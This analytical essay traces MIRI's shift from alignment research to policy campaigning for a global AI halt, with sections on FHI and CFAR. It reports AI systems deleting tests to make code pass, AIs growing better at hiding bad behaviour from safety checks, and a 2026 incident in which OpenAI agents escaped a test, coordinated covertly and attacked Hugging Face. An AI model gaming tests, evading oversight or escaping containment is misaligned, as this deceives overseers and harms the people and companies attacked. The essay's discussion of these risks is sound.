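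MIRI's staff knew how they had failed, and the details may have convinced them that any team would meet the same obstacles. Outsiders cannot check this because the work is still private. It is also hard to see how MIRI could have learned much from the details about the very different approaches of OpenAI and DeepMind.

A better defense is that *AGI Ruin* hardly relies on the failed program. Its arguments about hidden goals and untested conditions apply to any AI that developers train by rewarding the behavior they see. Readers can assess those arguments without knowing what happened at MIRI, and Christiano agreed with several of them. The arguments show that the problem is serious, but they don't show how long a much larger field would need to solve it. Yudkowsky's confidence on that point came largely from his own judgment of the field.

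### Whether to trust Yudkowsky's judgment

Many readers could not assess Yudkowsky's technical arguments and were inclined to defer to him. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, advised against this in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), which he wrote mostly after the April post. He listed forecasts by Yudkowsky that had turned out wrong or overconfident, including early predictions about nanotechnology and AGI, and his confidence that AI would advance in a sudden jump inside one project, without needing much computing power. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention but his dramatic conclusions did not deserve special weight.

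One reader replied that people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general view a lot of weight, because Yudkowsky had noticed important problems before others did. This advice is reasonable for deciding which dangers to study, but less helpful for deciding whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 99%, since nobody knows how large the correction should be. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

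Yudkowsky had long since rejected much of the thinking behind his predictions about nanotechnology and AGI by 2010. The forecast about computing power is more damaging, because it is part of the same view of AI that led him to expect a hard takeoff. In the 2021 conversations, he acknowledged that machine learning had advanced faster and earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He took this to mean that reality could be more extreme than his arguments required. That is true, but he had also been wrong about what kind of research would produce powerful AI.

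Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made too few checkable predictions, because his distinctive claims applied only to some later stage of AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the charge being true.

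Christiano's forecasts have held up better than Yudkowsky's so far, though not by a huge margin. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant pointed out that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The participant also reported that Christiano now saw only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

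### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Some researchers have since become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, once put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50% but has lowered it to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current methods seemed likely to be enough. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

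The optimists' best evidence is that developers have kept improving their AIs' behavior from one model to the next. When programmers asked earlier models to make a program pass its tests, the models sometimes deleted the tests. Newer models do this less often. AI companies also use AI heavily in their own research, and the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky feared has so far not happened.

The pessimists in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* answered that developers' safety checks rely partly on AIs being unable to hide bad behavior, and that AIs are getting better at hiding it as they improve. They also said that developers still have no reliable way to choose an AI's goals.

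Yudkowsky's premise that AGI is near has held up better than his others. His claim that current methods do not address the core difficulties is still unresolved. Researchers have learned more from existing systems than he expected, but nobody has yet tested their methods on an AI that could defeat humanity if it tried.

### New results or a shared mood

MIRI's leaders explained their pessimism thoroughly at the time, in the logs, the April post and *AGI Ruin*, but were less clear about what had changed. Their colleague guessed that they had gone from quite gloomy to even gloomier over several years. In 2014, before he ran MIRI, Soares reportedly gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He was more hopeful for a time after the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, then lost that hope as the politics got worse and he came to think less of some of the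 important people he had met there.

Much of the pessimism, then, was older than the failed program. The failure removed MIRI's own best hope, which is a good reason to become more pessimistic, but no theorem or experiment from 2021 or 2022 seems to have shown that alignment was harder than people had thought. Yudkowsky did cite AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's new program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics had once told him that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict them. AlphaFold 2 was good evidence that AI could become dangerous, but it had little bearing on whether people could align AI.

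The Covid-19 pandemic also made one critic, Christiano, more pessimistic. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes. But he did not come to share Yudkowsky's near certainty of failure, and neither did most people who worked on alignment full time. The disagreement probably came from older beliefs about how research succeeds and how suddenly AI would advance.

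MIRI's researchers did not all agree either. When the same colleague surveyed people in the field in 2021, five MIRI researchers answered, and they put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The most hopeful therefore saw a 34% chance of success, and the least hopeful saw a 2% chance. This spread is evidence against the idea that everyone at MIRI had simply adopted Yudkowsky's mood, though five answers cannot show what the whole staff thought. Still, all five were very pessimistic, and they worked in a small group with its own vocabulary. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* relays Hanson's observation that outsiders rarely learn the language of such groups, so they tend to criticize the general conclusion rather than the details. The group then gets few objections it finds worth answering.

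The biggest change in April 2022 was how much Yudkowsky was willing to say in public. Money and leadership do not explain the shift, since Soares was still in charge of MIRI and 2021 was its best year for donations. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried for a while not to panic people, that it had not helped, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He later said that the tone of discussion about AI safety had shifted quickly once he was the first to say that everybody was dead, and he thought others had been waiting for someone to speak first. Some of them may also have been following his lead, so their new pessimism is weak evidence that he was right.

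It was risky for a charity to tell its donors that it would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky considered the argument for exaggerating hope to attract resources and rejected it as dishonest and self-defeating, which suggests his pessimism was sincere. He was also worn out: he wrote that he had partly burned himself out when the odds of survival had looked about even, and in *AGI Ruin* he described himself as "one tired guy with health problems". His exhaustion may have contributed to his pessimism or resulted from it.

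Pessimism about the whole field also made MIRI's failure less embarrassing, because it implied that other teams would have failed too. But Soares had openly said that poor execution might have caused the failure, so MIRI was not just protecting its reputation.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dismissed restraint, writing that an agreement among the leading developers would only delay the disaster. This did not fit well with his conclusion, because delay is extremely valuable if researchers need decades and have only a few years.

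## The turn to policy and public campaigning, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 MIRI made delaying advanced AI its main goal. Yudkowsky took the case to the public first, in a long February interview on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast. In a March article in TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AIs. He wanted an international agreement that governments would enforce, if necessary, by bombing data centers that violated it. Twenty years earlier he had dismissed AI regulation as unworkable.

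That October Malo Bourgon, who had worked at MIRI for years, took over as chief executive, and Soares became president. In January 2024 Bourgon published a strategy update for MIRI with three objectives:

1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless users.
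2. Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal.
3. Research: continue some work on alignment, and do research that helps with the other two.

Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on. He wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

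MIRI still hoped that people would build superintelligence one day, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if they never did. Soares and Yudkowsky now thought that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of ability. They wanted to make people smarter first, for example by mind uploading, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Wei Dai had proposed something very close to this in 2011, when the institute still put Friendly AI first.

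### What changed in 2023

Bourgon gave three reasons for the new priorities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In a poll that fall, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how far away AGI was. The median was 9 years, and one answer of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6.

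The public had also responded better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and many people new to the subject reacted sensibly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, measured the article's effect on readers and thought the results were pretty good.

Bourgon's other reason was that prominent people had begun to speak up. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned publicly of the danger. In May hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and, according to Bensinger and colleagues, the three most cited living AI scientists. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which Chuck Schumer, then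 majority leader, opened by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

The first of these reasons is mainly evidence about AI, while the others are mostly evidence about audiences. The distinction matters because shorter timelines hurt every slow plan, including a treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment research has a 4% chance of succeeding if AGI is 20 years away and a 1% chance if it is 10 years away. A campaign for a halt has a 2% chance if AGI is 20 years away. If the campaign's chance is still 1.5% at 10 years, GPT-4 is a good reason to switch from research to campaigning. If it is only 0.5%, research is still the better choice. So MIRI also needed a reason to believe that governments could act quickly, and its main one was the response to the interview and the article.

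The response was real but fairly weak evidence. A week of heavy traffic shows that people were curious about an alarming article, and a legislator who asks about doomsday may still vote against every bill. Signatories risked little by endorsing the statement on extinction, since it named no policy, and the company heads who signed it went on building more powerful AI. As expert opinion, the statement was also modest evidence about the danger itself, though the signatories reported no new result.

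Public interest then faded for a while. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast page about Soares, describes how people began using AI for work, school and birthday parties and stopped discussing the end of the world. If MIRI had made its decision a year or two later, the evidence about audiences would have been much less encouraging.

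### The dissent of Lisa Thiergart

MIRI published an objection to the new strategy by Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, in the same document. She agreed that MIRI could help with a push on policy and communications in the short term. But she thought it had a greater advantage over other groups in research, and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work.

Thiergart also disagreed about whom to persuade. She did not expect much regulation within one to three years, and thought MIRI could achieve more by influencing decision makers at the AI companies and building agreement among scientists. She thought governments needed strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than philosophical arguments written for the general public. They also needed ways to measure whether an AI was safe, because regulators can't enforce a standard that nobody knows how to test.

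Her forecast has held up well. Almost three years later, Congress had passed none of the main bills on the most capable AI systems. People inside the companies moved sooner, and by the fall of 2026, according to MIRI, several chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown of the industry. Thiergart was right that they were worth persuading, though they may have been reacting to events more than to arguments.

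She was less clearly right about MIRI's advantage. MIRI's largest research program had failed, and it had published little in the style she recommended. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could run much bigger experiments. MIRI's advantage was more plausibly that it could say publicly what employees of those companies found awkward to say.

### A research group in politics

Many supporters welcomed the change, but some doubted that MIRI could carry it out. One wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment had the skills for politics. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little influence and discourage people from technical research. Others found the TIME article's tone unprofessional, or asked why an organization that wanted to convince officials published its views on internet forums.

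MIRI responded by hiring people to build up a communications team and a technical governance team. It also worked with groups that were freer to campaign, because American law limits how much lobbying a charity like MIRI may do. In late 2024 MIRI argued that its new case was simpler than the old one. The new case was that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if people built it before they were ready, and that they were nowhere near ready, so they should not build it. MIRI thought that few scientists were explaining this candidly, and that MIRI itself had a good record of spreading ideas.

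MIRI's research shrank more than Bourgon had suggested it would. In January 2024 he wrote about expanding the research team, but MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways in the middle of that year. By the end of 2025, MIRI supported only a small amount of its own alignment research.

During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, a much harsher critic argued that Yudkowsky had backed the wrong methods for building AGI, did not understand modern neural networks well and had never explained why his conclusions stayed the same when the technology changed. He added that people at MIRI reacted badly to criticism, which is a worse fault in a campaigner than in a researcher. He later admitted misremembering some of his evidence about Yudkowsky's old views.

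An employee of MIRI, speaking personally, replied that the choice of method had never been central. The employee argued that any AI able to do what people most want from it, such as ending wars, would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks make this harder because nobody designs what goes on inside them. The employee compared Yudkowsky to a spectator at a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. The spectator will often guess the next move wrong but can still be sure that Stockfish will win.

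The comparison does show how someone can be right about an outcome after many wrong guesses about how it would happen. But everyone knows that Stockfish is designed to win, while people disagree about what a superintelligence would try to do. Another participant objected that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone will die". An AI might prevail and still make a deal with people, or it might have no goals of its own.

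### A blunt message and a draft treaty

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. According to Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI's reasoning was that the public was tired of carefully tested, evasive messages and might oppose AI strongly if someone made the case plainly.

Most campaigners ask for something a politician could vote for this year and hope to get more later. MIRI thought this would mislead people, because anyone who heard a request for better testing would assume that better testing was enough. Yudkowsky accepted that a blunt message might put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening", he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. The risk is that a politician who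 thinks a shutdown is impossible has nothing else from MIRI to support, although the off switch is a partial alternative.

The governance team worked on what a shutdown would involve. It began with broad questions, such as whether inspectors could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI. In September 2025 it released a tentative treaty, which it then expanded into the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Member countries would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

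MIRI had long thought that nobody could enforce such limits, but frontier AI turned out to need huge numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips, however, so a fixed limit would become less safe with each year of progress. The plan therefore also restricts research, though ideas are much harder to inspect than data centers. Scher and his colleagues acknowledged this danger, and that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

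The team's other work was more conventional. It took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, answered requests for comment from government bodies and briefed officials. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher was invited to speak to the scientific advisory board of the UN secretary-general. But although MIRI thought time was very short, it said then that the team was only beginning to turn its general plans into specific measures, such as bills on chip tracking.

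### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

MIRI's biggest communication effort was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. In three parts, they explain why they think AI is dangerous, tell a story about how a disaster might happen, and discuss what to do. They say they mean the title literally. They expect any superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's to kill everyone on Earth.

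The book became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI did not expect to make money from it and has given few sales figures. Its supporters were unusually mixed and included the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke and Bengio. MIRI reported that interviews and other appearances by Yudkowsky or Soares had reached millions of viewers.

Reviewers took the book seriously but disagreed about whether it proved its case. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that many predictions of catastrophe had failed, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but he added that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right. Kraus thought the argument rested on three unsettled questions. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that Yudkowsky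 and Soares had reached the same conclusions as in 2008 even though AI now worked completely differently. She suggested that AIs trained on human writing might absorb some human values. That is possible, but an AI can also know human values in detail without acting on them, as Yudkowsky realized in 2002.

The book's weakest point was its confidence. Yudkowsky had put the chance that AI would kill a reporter he was meeting at 99.5%, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile. Even a 10% chance would be good reason to support strong measures, so by arguing for near certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares gave critics an easier claim to attack than their policy required. But they believe the stronger claim, and MIRI had decided not to adjust its message to suit audiences.

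### Money for the new strategy

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund campaigning. At the end of 2024 it expected to have two years of reserves, about $16 million. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to finish the year with $10 million, so donations and investment returns brought in only about $1 million.

In late 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped to raise $6 million, including $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give if other donors matched it. That would have restored its reserves to two years of spending at its planned $8 million a year. With $10 million, it would have hired faster and tried more experiments. Its communications team then had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

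Donors who wanted measurable results had little evidence to judge by. The employee who answered critics called the book a "slam dunk" but could not give outsiders a way to predict how well later projects would do. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

### The campaign of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Do not accept*, MIRI's campaign website, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up their own message board, and around 700 joined the attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book came out and lists the attack among several such events.

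MIRI increased its efforts that fall. It started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. It also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that suggest they were willing to cooperate on AI, presumably to answer the common objection that China would never agree to stop. Scher wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

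The November advertising campaign departed the most from MIRI's old habits. *Do not accept* is laid out like a contract that visitors have accepted without reading. Its terms include AIs that escape control, AIs that their makers don't understand, and companies that break their safety promises. One example is Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause development it could not make safe, then dropped the promise in 2026, arguing that a pause made no sense while rivals raced ahead.

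rcc, who shares MIRI's worries, doubted that the film would persuade anyone new. It does not define superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with the Trump administration's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI. It also makes people sad about human extinction without explaining why AI would cause it. Others replied that viewers already know the idea from films such as *The Terminator*, that explanations can come later, and that any advertising is better than none. rcc's criticism seems right about the film, since most people already agree that extinction would be bad. But the website does make arguments, and MIRI had plenty of longer explanations for anyone who wanted them.

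Some people who agreed with MIRI about the danger thought campaigns like this would be too slow. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expected superintelligence around early 2028 and argued that most nontechnical work on AI safety would not produce results in the 6 to 12 months that mattered. Jurkovic preferred lobbying California's government and pressing the companies to slow down on their own, and thought Congress would be a good target only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If Jurkovic's dates are right, politics would have to change much faster than it has so far for MIRI to get its treaty.

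### What governments have done

By December 2026 Congress had three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing of advanced AIs and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of all these measures, that provision is the closest to the halt MIRI wants, though it falls well short of one.

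Semafor reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders planned to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) described Sanders's proposal alongside bills from two Republican senators and reported that senators expected none of them to advance.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and it would let the federal government order a shutdown if a catastrophe threatened. The bill resembles the off switch in MIRI's 2024 update, but a company that had to shut down one model could still train the next, and MIRI wanted governments to be able to stop the whole field.

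The leading companies voluntarily committed to being more open about how they develop AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But an auditor can make development safer without slowing it down.

Several world leaders used the UN meetings of September 2026 to call for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions. No government has adopted MIRI's proposed treaty.

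### How much of this is due to MIRI

Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. MIRI says several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, which is plausible but hard to check. Nobody seems to have shown that a particular clause in a bill came from MIRI's work.

The people who pushed for laws in 2026 mostly cited that summer's incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding safety standards, citing the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the incidents a "warning shot". In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie likewise presents that bill as following the attack on Hugging Face.

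Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, drew further attention in September by warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he did not say what people should do about it. MIRI already had an answer, but it had not generated the public attention. Its own account of how the public conversation began starts with Coxon's resignation, the calls from inside the industry and the rogue AIs.

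MIRI was also no longer the only group making its demand. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) appeared in the same magazine that had published Yudkowsky in 2023. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, had earlier endorsed a celebrity-backed statement against superintelligence, according to *The AI midterms have already begun* (Hashim). The Future of Life Institute had organized that statement, so Beyer's interest may owe more to the institute than to MIRI.

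The best case for MIRI is that it prepared people to understand the incidents. In January 2024 Bourgon wrote that even if policymakers ignored calls for a halt, MIRI could lay groundwork for the time after a major but survivable AI disaster. Something like that happened in 2026, though on a smaller scale than "disaster" suggests. By then millions of people had heard the argument that companies grow AIs without understanding them, and the public could read a draft treaty. Campaigning for a halt had also come to seem less eccentric. In November 2026 Scott Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued about whether to urge companies to stop on their own, but both still supported campaigning for a global pause (Zvi, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

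Yet legislators would probably have responded to hundreds of AI agents attacking a company even if nobody had written the book. MIRI probably made the idea of a halt familiar somewhat sooner, but it has not come close to achieving one.

### When the audience is the evidence

MIRI explained the change within a year of making it and published a colleague's objection alongside its reasons. Some social explanations also fit the events poorly. A new chief executive did not bring in the plan, because Yudkowsky's interview, his article and the statement on extinction all came before Bourgon's appointment. No large donor appeared to pay for it either.

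It is harder to tell here whether MIRI followed evidence or an audience. A campaign works only if people listen, so their willingness to listen is good evidence about whether to run one. But attention was also welcome after two decades of being ignored, and MIRI had been without a main plan for two years. When public interest faded, MIRI kept the strategy and wrote a book. This suggests that it wanted more than attention, but also that evidence about audiences affected its decision to start campaigning much more than its decision to continue.

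Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom had worked for MIRI, became more worried in the same months, which supports the view that there was something new to learn from the AIs of 2023. Few signatories of the statement on extinction concluded, as MIRI had, that all frontier development had to stop. GPT-4 was evidence that AI was advancing fast, but the signatories still had to judge how hard alignment was and how far governments could be trusted to enforce a ban.

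MIRI gave up most of its remaining identity as a research institute and risked losing donors who had liked the mathematics. It gained a bestseller, meetings with legislators and far more public attention than agent foundations had brought. Its leaders appear to believe what they tell the public. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares thinks there is more than a 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has not added to his retirement savings for a decade. He stopped saving several years before MIRI had a campaign to promote.

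## How other early organizations responded to the same events

Five other early organizations shared MIRI's concern about advanced AI and saw the same progress. By the spring of 2023, when MIRI was turning to policy, the Future of Life Institute was calling for a pause, while DeepMind and OpenAI were building some of the most capable AIs in the world. The Future of Humanity Institute needed special permission to hire anyone, and the Center for Applied Rationality had largely stopped running workshops.

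### From human enhancement to AI at Oxford

Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with a three-year grant from the entrepreneur James Martin. Its first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that they sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills".

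By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on human enhancement. Academics and the public were still interested in the subject, but FHI's researchers thought it would matter much less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. In the meantime, FHI held its first conference on AI, in January 2011, and hired two technical AI safety researchers.

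The neural network results that impressed so many people began in 2012, too late to have started this change. Bostrom's reason was an argument that turned out to be deeper than he had expected. Like Yudkowsky in 2002, he discovered this while writing a chapter. But they did not reach their conclusions independently. Bostrom had been on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky had spoken at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and FHI staff had helped start the blog that first carried Yudkowsky's essays on rationality.

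The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) received most of its money for AI after it had changed its strategy. Up to 2016, a fifth of its funding came from the reinsurance company Amlin, for research on errors insurers might share because they all used the same catastrophe models. FHI's income grew substantially only after *Superintelligence* succeeded. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018.

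FHI stopped treating enhancement as a priority shortly before Wei Dai urged the Singularity Institute to put it first. FHI's researchers were judging only how much enhancement would change the world in the near future, so their decision did not address his proposal. Bostrom returned to the subject in 2014 with a paper on embryo selection.

### Governance six years before MIRI

FHI next expanded its work on AI policy, while MIRI was making its research private. According to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*, the institute hired a policy researcher, Miles Brundage, that year, and Bostrom finished a paper on whether AI developers should share their work. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up a program on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team. Sandberg says FHI made the change because a technical solution might not be enough, since getting developers to build and use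 AI safely was a separate set of problems.

One of those problems appears in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model that Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman first published in 2013. Its teams compete to finish the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by neglecting safety. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why they might. Suppose that two equally skilled teams each want only to win with a safe AI:

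1. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance that its AI is safe. Each team's chance of getting what it wants is 45%.
2. If one team cuts corners, it is certain to finish first, but its AI has only a 50% chance of being safe. Its chance rises to 50%, and the careful team's falls to zero.
3. The careful team therefore cuts corners too. Each team's chance is now 25%, and the risk of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%.

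Both teams would have done better if someone had made them be careful. In the full model, more teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about each other's progress can each increase the danger.

FHI and MIRI had both watched AlphaGo win. MIRI's leaders responded by looking for a replacement for gradient descent, and did not make policy their priority until 2023, after that research had failed. FHI was part of a university, where it was natural to hire a political scientist. It also had more internal disagreement. In a 2019 report, FHI researcher Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services rather than an agent with its own goals. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2012, which MIRI had rejected. People who expect many companies to provide AI as services have more reason to study companies and laws than people who expect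 a single dominant agent.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 its parent department, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Much of Open Philanthropy's large grant remained unspent. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

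In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Its staff had a joke unit of effort called the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. Sandberg writes that FHI was also partly to blame, because it invested too little in its relationship with the faculty and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

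The faculty had complaints too. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that FHI's staff traveled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its program for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized him for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. To the dismay of FHI's staff, the letter reached the faculty. (Ough wrote for *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor.)

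Oxford has explained very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the official reason was a lack of administrative capacity to manage FHI.

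In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996, because a critic was about to make it public. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The scandal can't have started the conflict, because the freeze began more than two years earlier, but it may have made FHI harder to save. Dislike of FHI's subject doesn't fully explain the closure either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was still operating in the same faculty when FHI closed.

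Nothing in this conflict was evidence about AI. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and many of its leading researchers had already left. It never took part as an institution in the argument over halting AI, and outsiders can't infer from its absence what its researchers thought of a halt.

### The Center for Applied Rationality and its donors

The Singularity Institute ran its own training in reasoning before it split off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in late 2012. *The Singularity Wars* explains that the training had brought in committed researchers but distracted the institute from AI. After the split, CFAR could offer the same training to people who cared about other causes. Between 2012 and 2020 it ran about 60 retreats of four days or more and charged $3,900 for its standard workshop.

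On 3 December 2016, CFAR announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would narrow its focus to the fairly small number of people working to prevent human extinction, especially from AI. Its staff thought AI safety needed people who could think well together more than it needed supporters. They planned to concentrate on AI researchers and graduate students, people in the effective altruism movement who wanted careers that did the most good, and "rationality geeks". CFAR would continue its general workshops, partly because it needed the fees.

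Readers quickly objected to teaching clear thinking in the service of a conclusion. One expected students to face more pressure to accept that AI safety was important without thinking it through, and would have preferred separate organizations for rationality and AI safety. Another had attended a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. CFAR replied nine days later with *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, which begins with people who wanted CFAR to stay neutral because they cared about AI. They thought a neutral CFAR could attract participants whom an open focus on AI would put off.

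CFAR's announcement presents no new evidence about AI progress, though that progress was impressive in 2016. Its funding had been pushing it in this direction for years. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Anna Salamon, who was often in charge of CFAR during this period, reports that a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave mainly because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI in some other way. The official purpose CFAR adopted in 2016 was therefore one that most of its donors were already funding. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1 million for general support in January 2018, along with $560,000 for a related set of programs.

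Salamon also describes a personal reason. She was afraid of AI all the time, and at workshops she paid most attention to guests who might do good safety research, donate money or spread CFAR's culture. She now thinks this made the whole community narrower and that the staff were trying to do something "to" their guests. The readers who objected in 2016 had feared much the same thing. But Salamon is describing CFAR's past workshops in general, so the official change probably reinforced the problem more than it created it.

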